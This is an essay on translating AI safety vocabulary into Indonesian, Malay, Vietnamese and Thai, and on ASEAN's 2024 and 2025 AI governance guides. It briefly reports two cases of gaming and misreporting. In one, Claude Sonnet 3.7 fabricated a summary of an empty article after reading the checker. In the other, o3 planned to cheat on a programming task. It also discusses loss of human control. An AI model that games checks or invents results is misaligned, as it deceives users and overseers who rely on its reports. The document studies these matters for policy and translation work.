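# How AI alignment and safety ideas are translated and received in Southeast Asia

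## AI safety ideas and the Southeast Asian setting

AI safety is the field of research and policy aimed at preventing harm from artificial intelligence systems, including harm from systems that behave in ways nobody intended. Its central terms, such as alignment, human oversight and existential risk, developed in English, mostly among researchers and companies in the United States and Britain. Southeast Asian governments have since written their own AI guides, circulars and laws, and the drafters had to find a local word for each term, substitute a more familiar idea, or leave the concept out.

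Southeast Asia also helps shape AI safety ideas. In May 2026, Singapore hosted a meeting where more than 100 participants discussed priorities for safety research. Indonesia, the Philippines and Singapore have representatives on the expert panel of the *International AI Safety Report*, the main international review of the science. The texts from the meeting and the panel are in English, though, and an idea that is clear in English may read quite differently when it appears in a ministry circular in Jakarta or a newspaper in Hanoi.

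### The basic terms

Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals and values its designers or users intend. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) defines it as a system's tendency to use its capabilities "in line with human intentions, values, or norms". The humans may be developers, users, a particular community or society as a whole, so a system can be aligned with one of these and not with another. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026) defines alignment as the work of creating or modifying AI to meet intended behaviour, goals and values, and notes that other authors use definitions that are not equivalent. Because the English term has no single agreed meaning, translators cannot expect to find one correct counterpart for it.

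An AI system can do what it was told and still miss what people meant. Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, gave language models a set of small tasks and told them that a program would loosely check whether every task had an answer in the right format. One task was to summarise an article, but its file was empty. In one run, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 noticed this, read the checking program and saw that it tested only the format. It then wrote a summary of an article that did not exist and received a high score.

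Misunderstanding does not always explain such behaviour. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a programming task on which OpenAI's model o3 produced a plan to cheat. When testers asked o3 whether the plan adhered to the user's intention, it answered "no" ten times out of ten, though on some other tasks it reliably answered yes. One common cause is what researchers call goal misspecification, in which the goal that people write down is only a stand-in for the goal they have. Rules against malicious users do not cover this case, because nobody meant any harm.

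AI safety is a wider term than alignment. The *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio and colleagues, calls a system safe if it is unlikely to cause harm through misuse or malfunction, and secure if it withstands technical interference such as cyberattacks or leaks of its source code. A model that gives any user instructions for making a poison is unsafe, even if it is secure.

Human oversight is people's ability to monitor, correct and stop an AI system. The report's long glossary has no entry for it but defines two related terms. "Control" covers the ability to adjust or halt a system's behaviour, and "human in the loop" is an arrangement in which a person reviews and approves actions before the system carries them out. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) also finds a gap in definitions, complaining that work on losing control of AI often leaves "control" itself undefined. The European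 Union's code of practice for general-purpose models, as quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), is more concrete and describes loss of control as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Those three abilities are a fair working description of what oversight has to preserve. The companion volume to the Singapore Consensus, on AI systems that act with little supervision, lists "interruptibility" and "human oversight" as separate principles, which is sensible because a person may be able to watch a system without being able to stop it.

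Frontier risk is severe risk from the most capable general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task and serve as the base for other systems. Examples include help with building weapons and loss of human control. The word "frontier" entered diplomacy through the declaration that governments issued at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England.

Existential risk is a narrower term, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The report's glossary has no entry for it either, but the chapter on loss of control covers outcomes as extreme as extinction and the disagreement over them. Some experts find such outcomes plausible, while others argue that AI systems will never develop the necessary capabilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. Despite this dispute, the milder problem is already a practical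 one. The Singapore Consensus, by Bengio and colleagues, describes capabilities and behaviours that undermine control as a major challenge to safety testing now and an early warning of something worse.

Frontier risks and extinction risks overlap, but they are not the same. An AI-assisted biological attack that could kill thousands of people is a frontier risk, but humanity would survive it. A government therefore does not take a position on extinction by writing about frontier risks.

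### Two English words with double meanings

In diplomacy and regulation, "alignment" has an older meaning than in AI safety. It refers to policy alignment, which is making the rules of different countries or bodies compatible. The first regional guide on AI, the *ASEAN Guide on AI Governance and Ethics* from the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN, 2024), uses both senses within a few pages. One of its stated aims is "encouraging alignment within ASEAN", meaning between governments and their frameworks. Its introduction then says that decisions made by AI should be "aligned with national and corporate values" and with wider ethical and social norms. The expanded guide on generative AI (ASEAN, 2025) also uses both senses, in a passage on the misalignment of advanced systems and in advice to seek alignment with the work of standards bodies.

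The use of "alignment" to mean agreement between parties is not particular to Southeast Asia. The Singapore Consensus says companies and nations have incentives to "find alignment and common interests", and a few pages later its glossary treats alignment as something done to an AI.

"Alignment" can mean matching a machine's behaviour to people's intentions, which is the AI safety sense, or matching one country's rules to another's, such as Thailand's to Malaysia's, which is policy alignment. Counting how often "align" occurs in a document is therefore nearly useless as a measure of its interest in AI safety. A drafter in English can leave the sense to the context, but a translator often has to choose, and a word that suits the harmonising of regulations may not suggest a machine with goals.

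"Oversight" needs the same care. Human oversight, as defined above, is a relation between people and a machine, as when a doctor reads a diagnostic tool's output and can overrule it. State supervision is a relation between a government and the companies or people who build or use AI, as when an inspector asks for documents or a ministry can fine a firm or withdraw its licence. Each can exist without the other. A regulator might inspect a lender every year while nobody at the lender can override its credit-scoring model, and a doctor can overrule a diagnostic tool in a country with no AI regulator. ASEAN uses the word in a third sense in the 2025 guide when it calls for "proper management oversight" of a system's development and deployment, meaning that an organisation's own managers oversee a project.

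In practice, the same law can provide for both human oversight of AI and state supervision of companies. It can require companies to build in a way for people to stop their systems, and require state inspections to check that they have done so. A law that requires only inspections does not ensure that anyone can stop the system.

### How ASEAN works

ASEAN, the region's intergovernmental body, was founded on 8 August 1967 and has its secretariat in Jakarta. The January 2026 reprint of its Charter (ASEAN, 2007) lists eleven member states: Brunei Darussalam, Cambodia, Indonesia, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, the Philippines, Singapore, Thailand, Timor-Leste and Vietnam. Timor-Leste, the newest member, applied in 2011 and joined on 26 October 2025 (ASEAN, *Forging a New Era*, 2025). Both AI guides predate its admission, and the 2024 guide describes ASEAN as having ten member states.

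The Charter is the treaty that sets out ASEAN's institutions and procedures. Member governments signed it in November 2007, and it took effect in December 2008. Article 20 bases decisions on "consultation and consensus" (reprinted in ASEAN, 2015) and does not provide for a vote if members cannot agree. In that case, the ASEAN Summit, the meeting of members' leaders, may decide how to reach the decision. Article 21 allows some members to go ahead without the others, known as "ASEAN Minus X", but only in carrying out economic commitments and only if there is consensus to do so.

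This procedure is likely to affect wording. Because a single determined government can hold up a text, the phrases that survive will tend to be those that Singapore, Vietnam and Myanmar can all accept.

It also helps to explain a preference for soft law, meaning guidance that states or companies are asked, but not legally bound, to follow. The 2024 guide is soft law. The ministers responsible for digital affairs endorsed it, as The ASEAN Magazine's *The ASEAN Economic Community Digest* reports, but its adoption is voluntary and it does not supersede any existing or future law. Soft law is easier to agree on, and it lets governments put a contested idea on paper without promising to act on it. Binding rules have to come from national governments, so the appearance of an AI safety idea in an ASEAN text is evidence that officials have encountered it, but only weak evidence that any member will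 act on it.

### A regional text that nobody has to translate

Under Article 34 of the Charter, "The working language of ASEAN shall be English." This is a practical choice for a group of states with so many languages. SEA-LION, a family of language models from Singapore's national AI programme, shows some of the range. The 2025 guide describes the latest version as supporting Indonesian, Burmese, Chinese, English, Filipino, Khmer, Lao, Malay, Tamil, Thai and Vietnamese, with Javanese, Sundanese and other regional languages to follow.

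English is also the language of the treaty itself. Article 53 concerns the deposit of the signed English original, and the entry in the UN's treaty series, the United Nations' *Charter of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations* (2007), lists English as the authentic text. Neither Article 34 nor Article 53 requires translation. Article 13 gives each member's national secretariat six tasks, which include keeping information on ASEAN matters and promoting awareness of ASEAN at home, but not translation. ASEAN (2012) did publish the Charter "in English and ASEAN languages", but the Charter is the founding document of the organisation in its modern form, and there is much less reason to translate a voluntary guide on a technical subject.

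Officials can draft, negotiate, endorse and publish a regional text on AI without translating it into the languages most people in the region read. The working groups don't have to decide how to say "misalignment" in Thai. That question first comes up later, when a ministry writes a national guideline, a company trains its staff or a journalist writes a story, and each may answer it differently. None of their translations is official unless a government or ASEAN makes it so, and a reader who has only the local version can't tell if it differs from the English.

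### Kept, narrowed, replaced, dropped

Drafters can keep, narrow, replace or drop an idea from an earlier text. An invented example is a rule about human control: "A person must be able to stop an AI system at any moment, whatever it is doing."

| Outcome | What the new text might contain | What has happened to the idea |
|---|---|---|
| Kept | "The operator shall be able to halt an AI system at any time and during any task." | The words differ; the rule is the same. |
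| Narrowed | "Hospitals shall be able to halt an AI system used in treatment." | Someone can still stop the machine, but only in one setting. |
| Replaced | "Providers of AI systems shall register with the ministry, which may suspend their licence." | State supervision stands where human oversight stood. |
| Dropped | Chapters on privacy, fairness and transparency, and no rule on stopping a system. | Nothing remains of it. |

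Real documents do not always fit the table neatly. A guideline may keep the heading "human oversight" but explain it as a manager's signature before purchase, which is a replacement despite the familiar words. Another text may never use the term but still require an operator to have a working off switch, so the rule matters more than the vocabulary. Changing "must" to "should" is a separate matter because it alters the force of a rule without changing its content.

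"Dropped" is the hardest of the four to establish. It requires searching the whole document, including annexes and definitions, for synonyms as well as the expected word. It also assumes that the drafters knew of the idea. Some drafters name their sources. ASEAN, for example, lists UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics and the European Union's ethics guidelines among the frameworks consulted for the 2024 guide. When drafters name no sources, similar wording may be coincidence, and they may never have encountered an idea that is missing from their document.

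Comparing texts in this way can show what a state wrote, when, for whom and with what legal force, but not what officials believe. A ministry may leave out existential risk because its staff think the idea absurd, because another agency objected, because they assume it is a problem for the countries that build the largest models, or because it was missing from the template they worked from. The published text would look the same in each case, but interviews and drafting records could help separate these explanations. The wording of a rule also doesn't show whether it is enforced. To know whether a rule on stopping AI systems has any effect, one would need to find the inspectors, their budget and the cases they have brought. A strict law that isn't enforced may change less than a voluntary guide that a government's own purchasing officers follow.

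## Words for alignment, safety and oversight in four languages

Indonesian, Malay, Vietnamese and Thai have everyday words for being safe, watching over something and controlling it, but the boundaries between these words' meanings differ from those in English. None of the four languages has an everyday word for alignment in the AI sense. The table lists the main candidate translations with their literal meanings. A dagger marks a translation made of ordinary words that may not be established as an AI term.

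| English | Indonesian | Malay | Vietnamese | Thai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | *keselamatan* (being safe); *keamanan* (being secure) | *keselamatan* (being safe) | *an toàn* (safe and whole) | ความปลอดภัย, *khwam plotphai* (freedom from danger) |
| Security | *keamanan* | *keselamatan*; *sekuriti* (loanword) | *an ninh* (peace and order); *an toàn* in computing | ความมั่นคง, *khwam mankhong* (firmness); ความมั่นคงปลอดภัย, *khwam mankhong plotphai* (firmness and freedom from danger) |
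| Alignment | *penyelarasan*† (bringing into harmony) | *penjajaran*† (putting in a row); *penyelarasan*† (coordination) | *căn chỉnh* (adjusting into line); *liên kết* (linking); "alignment" | การปรับให้สอดคล้อง†, *kan prap hai sotkhlong* (adjusting to accord); การจัดแนว†, *kan chat naeo* (arranging in line) |
| Oversight | *pengawasan* (watching over) | *pengawasan*; *penyeliaan* (supervising staff) | *giám sát* (watching and inspecting) | การกำกับดูแล, *kan kamkap dulae* (directing and looking after) |
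| Control | *kendali* (reins); *pengendalian* (controlling) | *kawalan* (guarding, control) | *kiểm soát* (checking, control) | การควบคุม, *kan khuapkhum* (controlling) |
| Existential risk | *risiko eksistensial*† | *risiko kewujudan*† (risk of existence) | *rủi ro tồn vong*† (risk of surviving or perishing) | ความเสี่ยงต่อการดำรงอยู่ของมนุษยชาติ† (risk to humanity's continued existence) |

National dictionaries would be the natural place to settle such questions, but new terms can take a long time to reach them. Indonesia's language agency, Badan Bahasa, publishes the *Kamus Besar Bahasa Indonesia* (KBBI), and Dewan Bahasa dan Pustaka in Malaysia and the Royal Society in Thailand do similar work. Badan Bahasa's *Kebijakan Pengembangan Bahasa* (2024) describes a programme to add 80,000 entries to the KBBI, two-fifths of the planned total of 200,000. Even a familiar practice can lack an official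 term. In *Pengawasan Komuniti dan Pencegahan Jenayah di Malaysia*, Azman found no specific term in Dewan Bahasa's database for "community policing", police work done together with residents, although Malaysians had been running neighbourhood patrols for years. Official terms for new ideas from AI research may also be slow to appear.

### Safety and security

The overlap between "safety" and "security" is clearest in Malay. On the translators' site ProZ, Anidahanum Meor Adam explained in *Security* (2019) that both words become *keselamatan*, so a security guard is a *pengawal keselamatan*. Kaikki.org's *"keselamatan" meaning in Malay*, a dictionary entry drawn from Wiktionary, lists safety as the first sense and security as the second. GETA-LIRMM's *French-English-Malay dictionary* gives the adjective *selamat* for both "safe" and "secure". Malaysian laws also use *keselamatan* for both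 meanings. The Occupational Safety and Health Act 1994 is the *Akta Keselamatan dan Kesihatan Pekerjaan*, and the Cyber Security Act 2024 is the *Akta Keselamatan Siber*.

AI safety researchers need to distinguish safety from security, but the Malay word *selamat* can mean both "safe" and "secure". A secure model that gives out poison recipes would literally be *tidak selamat, walaupun selamat*, or "not safe, although safe". A translator can make the sentence clear by stating who needs protection from what. A heading such as *Keselamatan AI* is too short for that, and a reader who knows the Cyber Security Act may think it refers to protecting AI systems from attack.

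Indonesian shares the nouns *keselamatan* and *keamanan* with Malay but uses them differently. The United Nations Security Council is the *Majlis Keselamatan* in Malay and the *Dewan Keamanan* in Indonesian. In Malaysian official prose, *keamanan* tends to mean peace. Majlis Keselamatan Negara's national security policy, *Dasar Keselamatan Negara 2021-2025*, uses "kemerdekaan, keamanan dan kesejahteraan" to mean the country's independence, peace and well-being. Kementerian Dalam Negeri's *Dasar Keselamatan dan Ketenteraman Awam*, a Home Ministry policy on public security and order, makes the same distinction between *keselamatan* as security and *keamanan* as peace. Wiktionary's entry for the Indonesian *keamanan* lists "safety; security" first and peace second. A Malaysian and an Indonesian official could therefore take the phrase *keamanan AI* to refer to different subjects.

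Indonesian often uses *keamanan* for safety as well as security. LanGeek's *safety*, a page for language learners, uses it for the safety of visitors to a park with new lighting, and food safety is *keamanan pangan*, even when the only hazard is bacteria. For accidents at work, however, the relevant 1970 law uses *keselamatan kerja*. The 2009 aviation law defines both terms. *Keselamatan penerbangan* means that aircraft, airports and navigation meet safety requirements, while *keamanan penerbangan* means protection of flights against unlawful acts. An Indonesian drafter could borrow this distinction to separate AI safety from AI security, using *keselamatan AI* for safety. *Keselamatan* is also the Christian term for salvation, as Kaikki.org's *"keselamatan" meaning in Indonesian* records, but that would mislead few readers of a technical document.

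Vietnamese has *an toàn* for safety and *an ninh* for security, but in computing *an toàn* can also mean what English speakers call security. The 2015 law on network information security, the *Luật An toàn thông tin mạng*, defines its subject as protecting information and systems from threats such as unauthorised access, disclosure and disruption. The 2018 cybersecurity law, the *Luật An ninh mạng*, deals with online activity that could harm national security, social order or people's lawful rights. In December 2025 the National Assembly passed a single law to replace both, under the *an ninh* title. *An toàn AI* is still the right translation of "AI safety", but an IT manager could take it to mean passwords and firewalls, and *an ninh AI* would suggest police work.

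Thai legislators have used all three Thai expressions in the table. The 2011 act on occupational safety has *khwam plotphai* in its title, the 2008 act on internal security has *khwam mankhong*, and the Cybersecurity Act of 2019 combines the two as *khwam mankhong plotphai*. However, the National Security Council's journal *มุมมองความมั่นคง* ("Perspectives on Security") uses ความมั่นคงทางไซเบอร์ for cybersecurity, omitting *plotphai* (freedom from danger). The full compound suits an official who means both things, but a requirement for *khwam mankhong plotphai* in an AI system leaves it unclear whether the system must withstand attack, avoid hurting people, or both.

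English doesn't always separate "safety" from "security". CIPedia's *Security*, an entry in an online glossary on critical infrastructure, notes that some languages have one term for both, but it also quotes a European Union electricity directive in which "security" includes "technical safety".

All four languages can also distinguish safety from security when officials need to, as their terms for food policy show. Food safety is about whether a meal will make someone ill, and food security is about whether people have enough to eat. Indonesian officials write *keamanan pangan* for the first and *ketahanan pangan*, literally food resilience, for the second. Malaysian officials use *keselamatan makanan* and *sekuriti makanan*, which borrows the English word "security". Vietnamese has *an toàn thực phẩm* and *an ninh lương thực*, and Thai uses *plotphai* and *mankhong*. So if a text on AI doesn't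 separate safety from security, the language is only part of the explanation. The drafters may not have had a reason to separate them.

### Competing words for alignment

The English term "alignment" is a metaphor. GreaterWrong's *AI alignment*, a wiki entry by people in the AI safety community, compares it to aiming a rocket, which is a separate job from building one. Translators can try to keep the image of a line and a direction, or drop it and write about agreement.

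*Penyelarasan*, the obvious candidate in Indonesian, comes from *selaras*, "in harmony" or "in tune". Officials use it for bringing regulations or programmes into agreement, and in Malay a *penyelaras* is a coordinator, so the word fits policy alignment better than AI alignment. *Penjajaran*, from *jajar*, "row", keeps the image of a line and brings to mind text on a page or the wheels of a car. It sounds less bureaucratic, but it loses the idea of a goal, since wheels can be in line with each other whichever way the car is heading.

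Vietnamese writers use at least three terms for alignment. A Vietnamese article on the technology site HackerNoon, apparently translated from English, uses two of them in one passage, *căn chỉnh* for the alignment mechanisms that attackers try to defeat and *sự liên kết của AI* for AI alignment as a topic. *Căn chỉnh* means adjusting something until it lines up, such as a machine part or the margin of a page. *Liên kết* means linking or association, and it also appears in the Vietnamese name of the Non-Aligned Movement, *Phong trào Không liên kết*, where it refers to alignment between states. A reader new to the subject would have little reason to think the two terms refer to the same idea.

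The third solution is to keep the English word. In *AI Safety & Alignment*, a guide for Vietnamese software developers, jvinhit writes "alignment" and explains it as *thuần hóa*, taming or domesticating a model so that it becomes useful, safe and honest. According to the guide, an untamed model may state falsehoods with confidence, help someone build a bomb or leak its training data. Unlike "adjusting", "taming" conveys that the thing being trained already has tendencies of its own. But it also suggests obedience, and a job that the trainers complete before the product ships, whereas OpenAI's o3 had already been through alignment training when METR caught it planning to cheat.

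Translators into Thai face a similar choice. *Kan chat naeo* means arranging in line, as a typist does with text. *Kan prap hai sotkhlong*, adjusting something so that it accords, comes closer to what researchers mean, but Thai readers will expect to be told what the system should accord with. Officials already use *sotkhlong* for policies that are consistent with a national plan, so Thai readers, too, may easily think of the policy sense.

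None of these words looks settled. Two Vietnamese web pages show that usage varies, but they are far too few to tell which word is becoming standard. For the other three languages, the wording in ministries' own guidelines is better evidence, since a word in an official text is more likely to spread than one on a blog.

### Oversight, control and existential risk

Oversight is easier to translate, but the available words tend to suggest surveillance and regulation. Kaikki.org's *"pengawasan" meaning in Indonesian* defines the word as "oversight, surveillance". Its root is *awas*, "watch out", and LanGeek calls the cameras in a park *kamera pengawas*. Regulators use the word too, as in the name of Indonesia's food and drug agency, the *Badan Pengawas Obat dan Makanan*. *Pengawasan* can therefore describe a doctor checking a diagnostic tool, an inspector checking the hospital or a camera watching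 the car park. Vietnamese *giám sát* has a similar range, from security cameras to the National Assembly's scrutiny of the government. In Thai, the usual expression for regulating an industry is *kamkap dulae*.

A Malaysian policing term shows how *pengawasan* can leave unclear who is watching whom. *Konsep dan Perkembangan Program Pengawasan Komuniti di Malaysia* gives *pengawasan komuniti* as the Malay for "community policing" and explains it in English as "supervision of the community". Residents were supposed to be partners, but the Malay phrase could equally mean that they are the ones being watched.

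It is less clear whether *pengawasan* includes the power to intervene. A management course text from Universitas Esa Unggul, a university in Jakarta, treats it as closely related to *pengendalian* and gives "controlling" as the English for both. The text uses the example of a car, whose driver sets its direction and speed through various devices. If some of them fail, the car no longer does what the driver wants and is out of control. This is very close to what AI researchers mean by loss of control. A reader trained in this tradition may take *pengawasan* to include the power to intervene, while someone who thinks first of cameras may not. A drafter who wants people to be able to stop a system would do better to write *menghentikan*, "to stop".

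Translators of "existential risk" must choose between a loanword as obscure as the English and a plainer phrase that covers less. An Indonesian reader may know *eksistensial* mainly from philosophy or from talk of personal crises. Vietnamese *hiện sinh*, the word used for existentialism, would have the same problem. *Tồn vong*, "surviving or perishing", is much clearer, but Vietnamese writers also use it for the fate of a nation or a regime, so it needs the words "of humanity" after it. The Thai phrase in the table already mentions humanity. These plainer phrases refer only to survival, while the English definition also includes a future in which people survive but permanently lose their prospects.

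### One sentence there and back

Small shifts in meaning add up when the terms appear in the same sentence. The translations below of "AI safety requires alignment and human oversight" are literal, like those a hurried translator might produce.

| Language | Translation | Back into English |
|---|---|---|
| Indonesian | *Keamanan AI membutuhkan penyelarasan dan pengawasan manusia.* | AI security requires harmonisation and human supervision. |
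| Malay | *Keselamatan AI memerlukan penjajaran dan pengawasan manusia.* | AI safety (or security) requires lining up and human supervision. |
| Vietnamese | *An toàn AI đòi hỏi sự căn chỉnh và giám sát của con người.* | AI safety requires adjustment and monitoring by humans. |
| Thai | ความปลอดภัยของ AI ต้องอาศัยการปรับให้สอดคล้องและการกำกับดูแลโดยมนุษย์ | The safety of AI depends on adjustment for consistency and regulation by humans. |

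The Indonesian version has moved furthest. It could come from a cybersecurity memo asking agencies to harmonise their rules and put staff in charge of compliance. It can also be read as a call to harmonise and supervise *people*, because *pengawasan manusia* has the same form as *pengawasan obat*, "supervision of drugs", where the second noun names the thing being supervised. Context makes this reading unlikely, and adding *oleh*, "by", before *manusia* rules out the idea that people are being supervised. The Malay sentence has the same weakness.

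The change in meaning is harder to spot in Vietnamese. "By humans" can modify both nouns, so people do the adjusting as well as the monitoring. In English, alignment can be a state that a system is in or fails to reach, but the Vietnamese wording makes it a task, which a developer could claim to have done whether or not it worked. The Thai sentence has the same problem, and it also leaves out the standard that the system should be consistent with.

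A longer translation avoids nearly all of these problems. *Agar AI tidak membahayakan manusia, tujuannya harus sesuai dengan maksud manusia, dan manusia harus dapat memantau, mengoreksi, dan menghentikannya* translates back into English as "For AI not to endanger people, its goals must match human intentions, and people must be able to monitor, correct and stop it." The sentence is more than twice as long as the first Indonesian version and, like the English, doesn't specify which humans' intentions count. Indonesian can express the ideas well, but problems arise with the short labels, which ministries use in headings and journalists use in headlines.

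### The case for keeping the English words

Many engineers would see little point in translating these terms. They read papers in English, use the English terms at work and understand one another. jvinhit's guide, written for such readers, uses English terms like "training data", "bias" and "red teaming" in Vietnamese sentences. Loanwords make the research literature easier to find and avoid the confusion between *căn chỉnh* and *liên kết*. They are also often more widely used than official coinages. The Royal Society's dictionary records *khanittakon* as another word for a computer, but Thais say *khomphiotoe*. Latvian and Lithuanian are in a similar position. In *Human Intelligence vs Artificial Intelligence*, Šostaka, Borzovs and Zuters describe how most computing terms start out in English and specialists then create equivalents in those two languages, a process they call secondary term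 creation.

The objection holds for engineers, and talking them out of a word that works would be a waste of effort. It is weaker for officials. Those who have spent years in regional meetings already take "alignment" to mean agreement between governments, so keeping the English word keeps that ambiguity. Indonesia's 2009 law on the national language also requires legislation to be in Indonesian. A drafter there can adopt a loanword, but still has to define it in Indonesian if the rule is to be clear.

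In 2020 the digital-rights group EngageMedia announced a Thai version of a three-part series by Jun-E Tan on AI in Southeast Asia. EngageMedia's *Series on AI and Southeast Asia now available in Thai* calls such translation difficult because many technical terms have no counterpart or literal translation in other languages. The volunteer translator, Teerada Na Jatturas, a social scientist and UNESCO consultant, said the work went faster because she had already learned many of the terms for her thesis on how states and companies control the internet. She therefore came to AI through privacy, surveillance and civil rights, and those were the subjects she already had Thai words for.

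The post gives no examples of difficult words and does not mention alignment, so it is evidence only of a general problem. It is more useful on who the translations are for. Teerada wanted dissidents, refugees, women and minorities who don't know English to learn about online privacy and digital rights in their own languages, so that they could defend themselves against states and corporations. Leaving "alignment" in English in a Thai sentence would not help these readers.

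A practical solution may be to print the English term and explain it in the local language, as jvinhit already does. Readers' understanding then depends on the explanation. A legislator who has read that alignment means taming will probably ask the company whether its model obeys. One who has read that it means making a system pursue what people intend can ask harder questions, such as whose intentions the model pursues and how anyone checked that it does.

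## ASEAN's guides on AI governance, 2024 and 2025

ASEAN has published two guides on AI governance. The first, from February 2024, is a handbook for organisations that build or use AI. The second, from January 2025, extends it to generative AI, such as chatbots and image generators. An official who wants regional wording on human oversight, alignment or frontier risk would probably look in these guides first.

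### A handbook for companies

The 2024 guide covers commercial rather than military uses of what ASEAN calls traditional AI, meaning systems that predict, filter or recommend. Most of its advice is for developers, who build AI systems, and deployers, who put them to use, such as a hospital that buys a diagnostic tool. The Asia Group's *ASEAN Declaration on AI Policy*, a consultancy's commentary, called the guide "relatively business-friendly", and its examples fit that description, since four of the six organisations it features are companies, including Gojek, the Indonesian ride-hailing and payments firm. The other two are Singaporean government bodies.

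The guide has seven principles.

| Principle | What it means for a developer or deployer |
|---|---|
| Transparency and explainability | Tell people when AI is in use and explain its decisions in terms they can follow. |
| Fairness and equity | Test regularly for bias and correct it. |
| Security and safety | Protect the system against attack, assess its risks and make sure people can intervene. |
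| Human-centricity | Design for people's benefit and avoid tricks that steer them into bad choices. |
| Privacy and data governance | Collect, store and delete data lawfully, and control who can see it. |
| Accountability and integrity | Answer for the system's decisions and correct its errors. |
| Robustness and reliability | Test that the system copes with errors and unexpected input. |

The word "existential" appears in neither guide, and the 2024 text also doesn't contain "frontier" or "misalignment". ASEAN does address human oversight under security and safety, where it advises precautions so that people can step in to prevent harm, or so that the system can safely disengage itself. The driver of a self-driving car, for example, should be able to return to manual driving "whenever they wish". This rule preserves almost all of the idea of oversight, but it applies only to cars.

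An annex turns the guide into a risk assessment template of 39 questions, which ASEAN adapted from a self-assessment guide that Singapore's Personal Data Protection Commission issued in 2020. Twenty-three questions are about operations, mainly data quality and model documentation, and only four are about human involvement. One of those four is how staff will take control of a safety-critical system, or whether the system can disengage itself. The suggested practice is to consider whether controls for a "graceful shutdown" are necessary and feasible. A company that fills in the template therefore has to address shutdown controls, but it can answer that it considered them and decided against them.

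### Three levels of human involvement

The 2024 guide's most detailed advice on oversight is about how much of a decision to leave to the AI, with three levels of human involvement. With a *human in the loop*, the AI only makes recommendations and a person decides, as when a doctor uses a prediction to reach a diagnosis. With a *human over the loop*, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can take over, as when a car steers itself while the driver keeps both hands on the wheel. With a *human out of the loop*, the system acts by itself and no one can override it, as when a shopping site chooses which products to show a customer.

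To choose a level of human involvement, an organisation estimates how severe the harm could be, how probable it is and how many people it could affect. A human is generally needed in the loop when severity and probability are both high, while the system can run with minimal intervention when both are low. The organisation can then consider whether the harm is reversible, whether people can obtain redress and whether human involvement is workable.

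Suppose a lender in Surabaya uses a model to decide on 50,000 applications for small business loans each month. A shopkeeper wrongly refused a loan may have to close, so the harm can be severe, although some applicants will find credit elsewhere. If the model wrongly refuses 2 per cent of applicants, it harms 1,000 people a month. By the guide's reasoning, this is a high-risk system, and a loan officer should make the decisions, using the model's output as advice.

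At five minutes per application, officers would need about 4,170 hours a month, the work of 26 full-time staff, which the lender might call unworkable. If the model recommends refusing 10,000 applicants, officers could check those cases alone in about 830 hours, the work of roughly five people. The lender could reasonably use a human in the loop for refusals and a human over the loop for approvals, where officers watch the results and can suspend the model. The five officers would still need time to read the files properly, because ASEAN warns of "rubber stamping", where someone used to an accurate system clicks "approve" out of habit and misses its occasional error.

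The method is easy to use, but the guide's four-square grid has no square for medium risk. High risk covers systems with high severity "and/or" high probability of harm, and minimal risk covers those with low values on both. Companies can fill the gap with their own judgement, as the guide invites them to, but two lenders could then classify the same model differently and both claim to have followed the guide.

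Feasibility is a bigger problem. The guide gives high-speed financial trading as a case where keeping a human in the loop would not be feasible. This is true, but such systems can also do a lot of damage before anyone reacts. ASEAN does not specify when a system too fast to supervise should be ruled out, so a company could treat speed as a reason for less oversight.

The third level also allows for AI systems that nobody can override, provided that little can go wrong. The guide makes human oversight depend on risk, so oversight is narrower than under a rule that people must always be able to stop an AI system. That is sensible for shopping recommendations, but the company itself carries out the risk assessment that determines how much oversight a system gets.

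### Frontier risk in the 2025 guide

ASEAN's digital ministers adopted the expanded guide on 17 January 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *ASEAN*, an entry in a database of digital regulation. The guide is for policymakers rather than companies. Its recommendations come under the same nine headings, in the same order, as Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework for Generative AI (2024), which the guide lists as a source. The heading "Safety and Alignment Research & Development" therefore came to ASEAN from a national framework already written in English, and did not have to be translated into a Southeast Asian language.

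The list of sources also includes the 2024 interim version of what became the *International AI Safety Report*, so the drafters had encountered the research debate on loss of control and chose what to write about it. They also consulted the consulting firm Accenture, whose internal AI programme is one of the guide's four case studies. The guide's estimate that generative AI could be worth nearly S$6 trillion to the Asia-Pacific region through 2038 comes from an Accenture report.

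Section 2.1 of the guide covers six present-day risks, carried over from 2024: convincing mistakes, disinformation, deepfakes and fraud, copyright infringement, loss of privacy, and bias. In Section 2.2, "Frontier and Systemic Risks for Future Consideration", ASEAN describes frontier risks as concerning the "use, controllability, and value-alignment" of highly advanced systems. Use includes help with biological weapons, and controllability concerns whether AI could become independent of human constraint. ASEAN presents misalignment as a concern for "the longer term".

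Section 2.2, on frontier risks, runs to about 420 words, while section 2.1 describes its six risks in about 170. But the 2024 guide had already described those six more fully, and only about 120 words of section 2.2 deal with controllability and misalignment. The section also covers scams, deepfake pornography, jobs, energy use and water consumption. The recommendations put less emphasis on frontier risks, with one page on safety and alignment research, compared with four on data, three on security and two on labelling AI-generated content.

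The guide also uses the word "frontier" loosely. Section 2.1 lists phishing emails among present-day risks, but section 3.6 gives AI-written phishing as an example of a frontier risk. A reader could conclude that a ministry running a campaign against scam emails is already working on frontier AI.

The guide's single sentence on misalignment is hard to follow even in English. It describes "agentic, self-improving AI systems" that work without human oversight and "pursue such goals in a way that harms human interests". No goals appear earlier in the guide, so "such goals" refers to nothing. A translator working into Thai or Vietnamese would have to guess what the goals are or leave them out.

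The sentence also narrows the idea of misalignment, which, as researchers use the term, does not require a system that improves itself or escapes supervision. Claude Sonnet 3.7 did neither when it summarized a non-existent article. A policymaker who knows misalignment only from the ASEAN guide would have no reason to connect it with a chatbot that cheats on a routine task.

### Alignment methods under another name

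Two of the best-known alignment methods, reinforcement learning from human feedback and Constitutional AI, appear in section 1.3, under the principle of security and safety. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people choose the better of two answers from a model. Developers train a second model to predict these choices, then train the first model to give answers that the second rates highly. In Constitutional AI, developers write a set of principles, and an AI model uses them to criticise and revise answers and to judge which of two is better. The model's judgments replace much of the human comparison.

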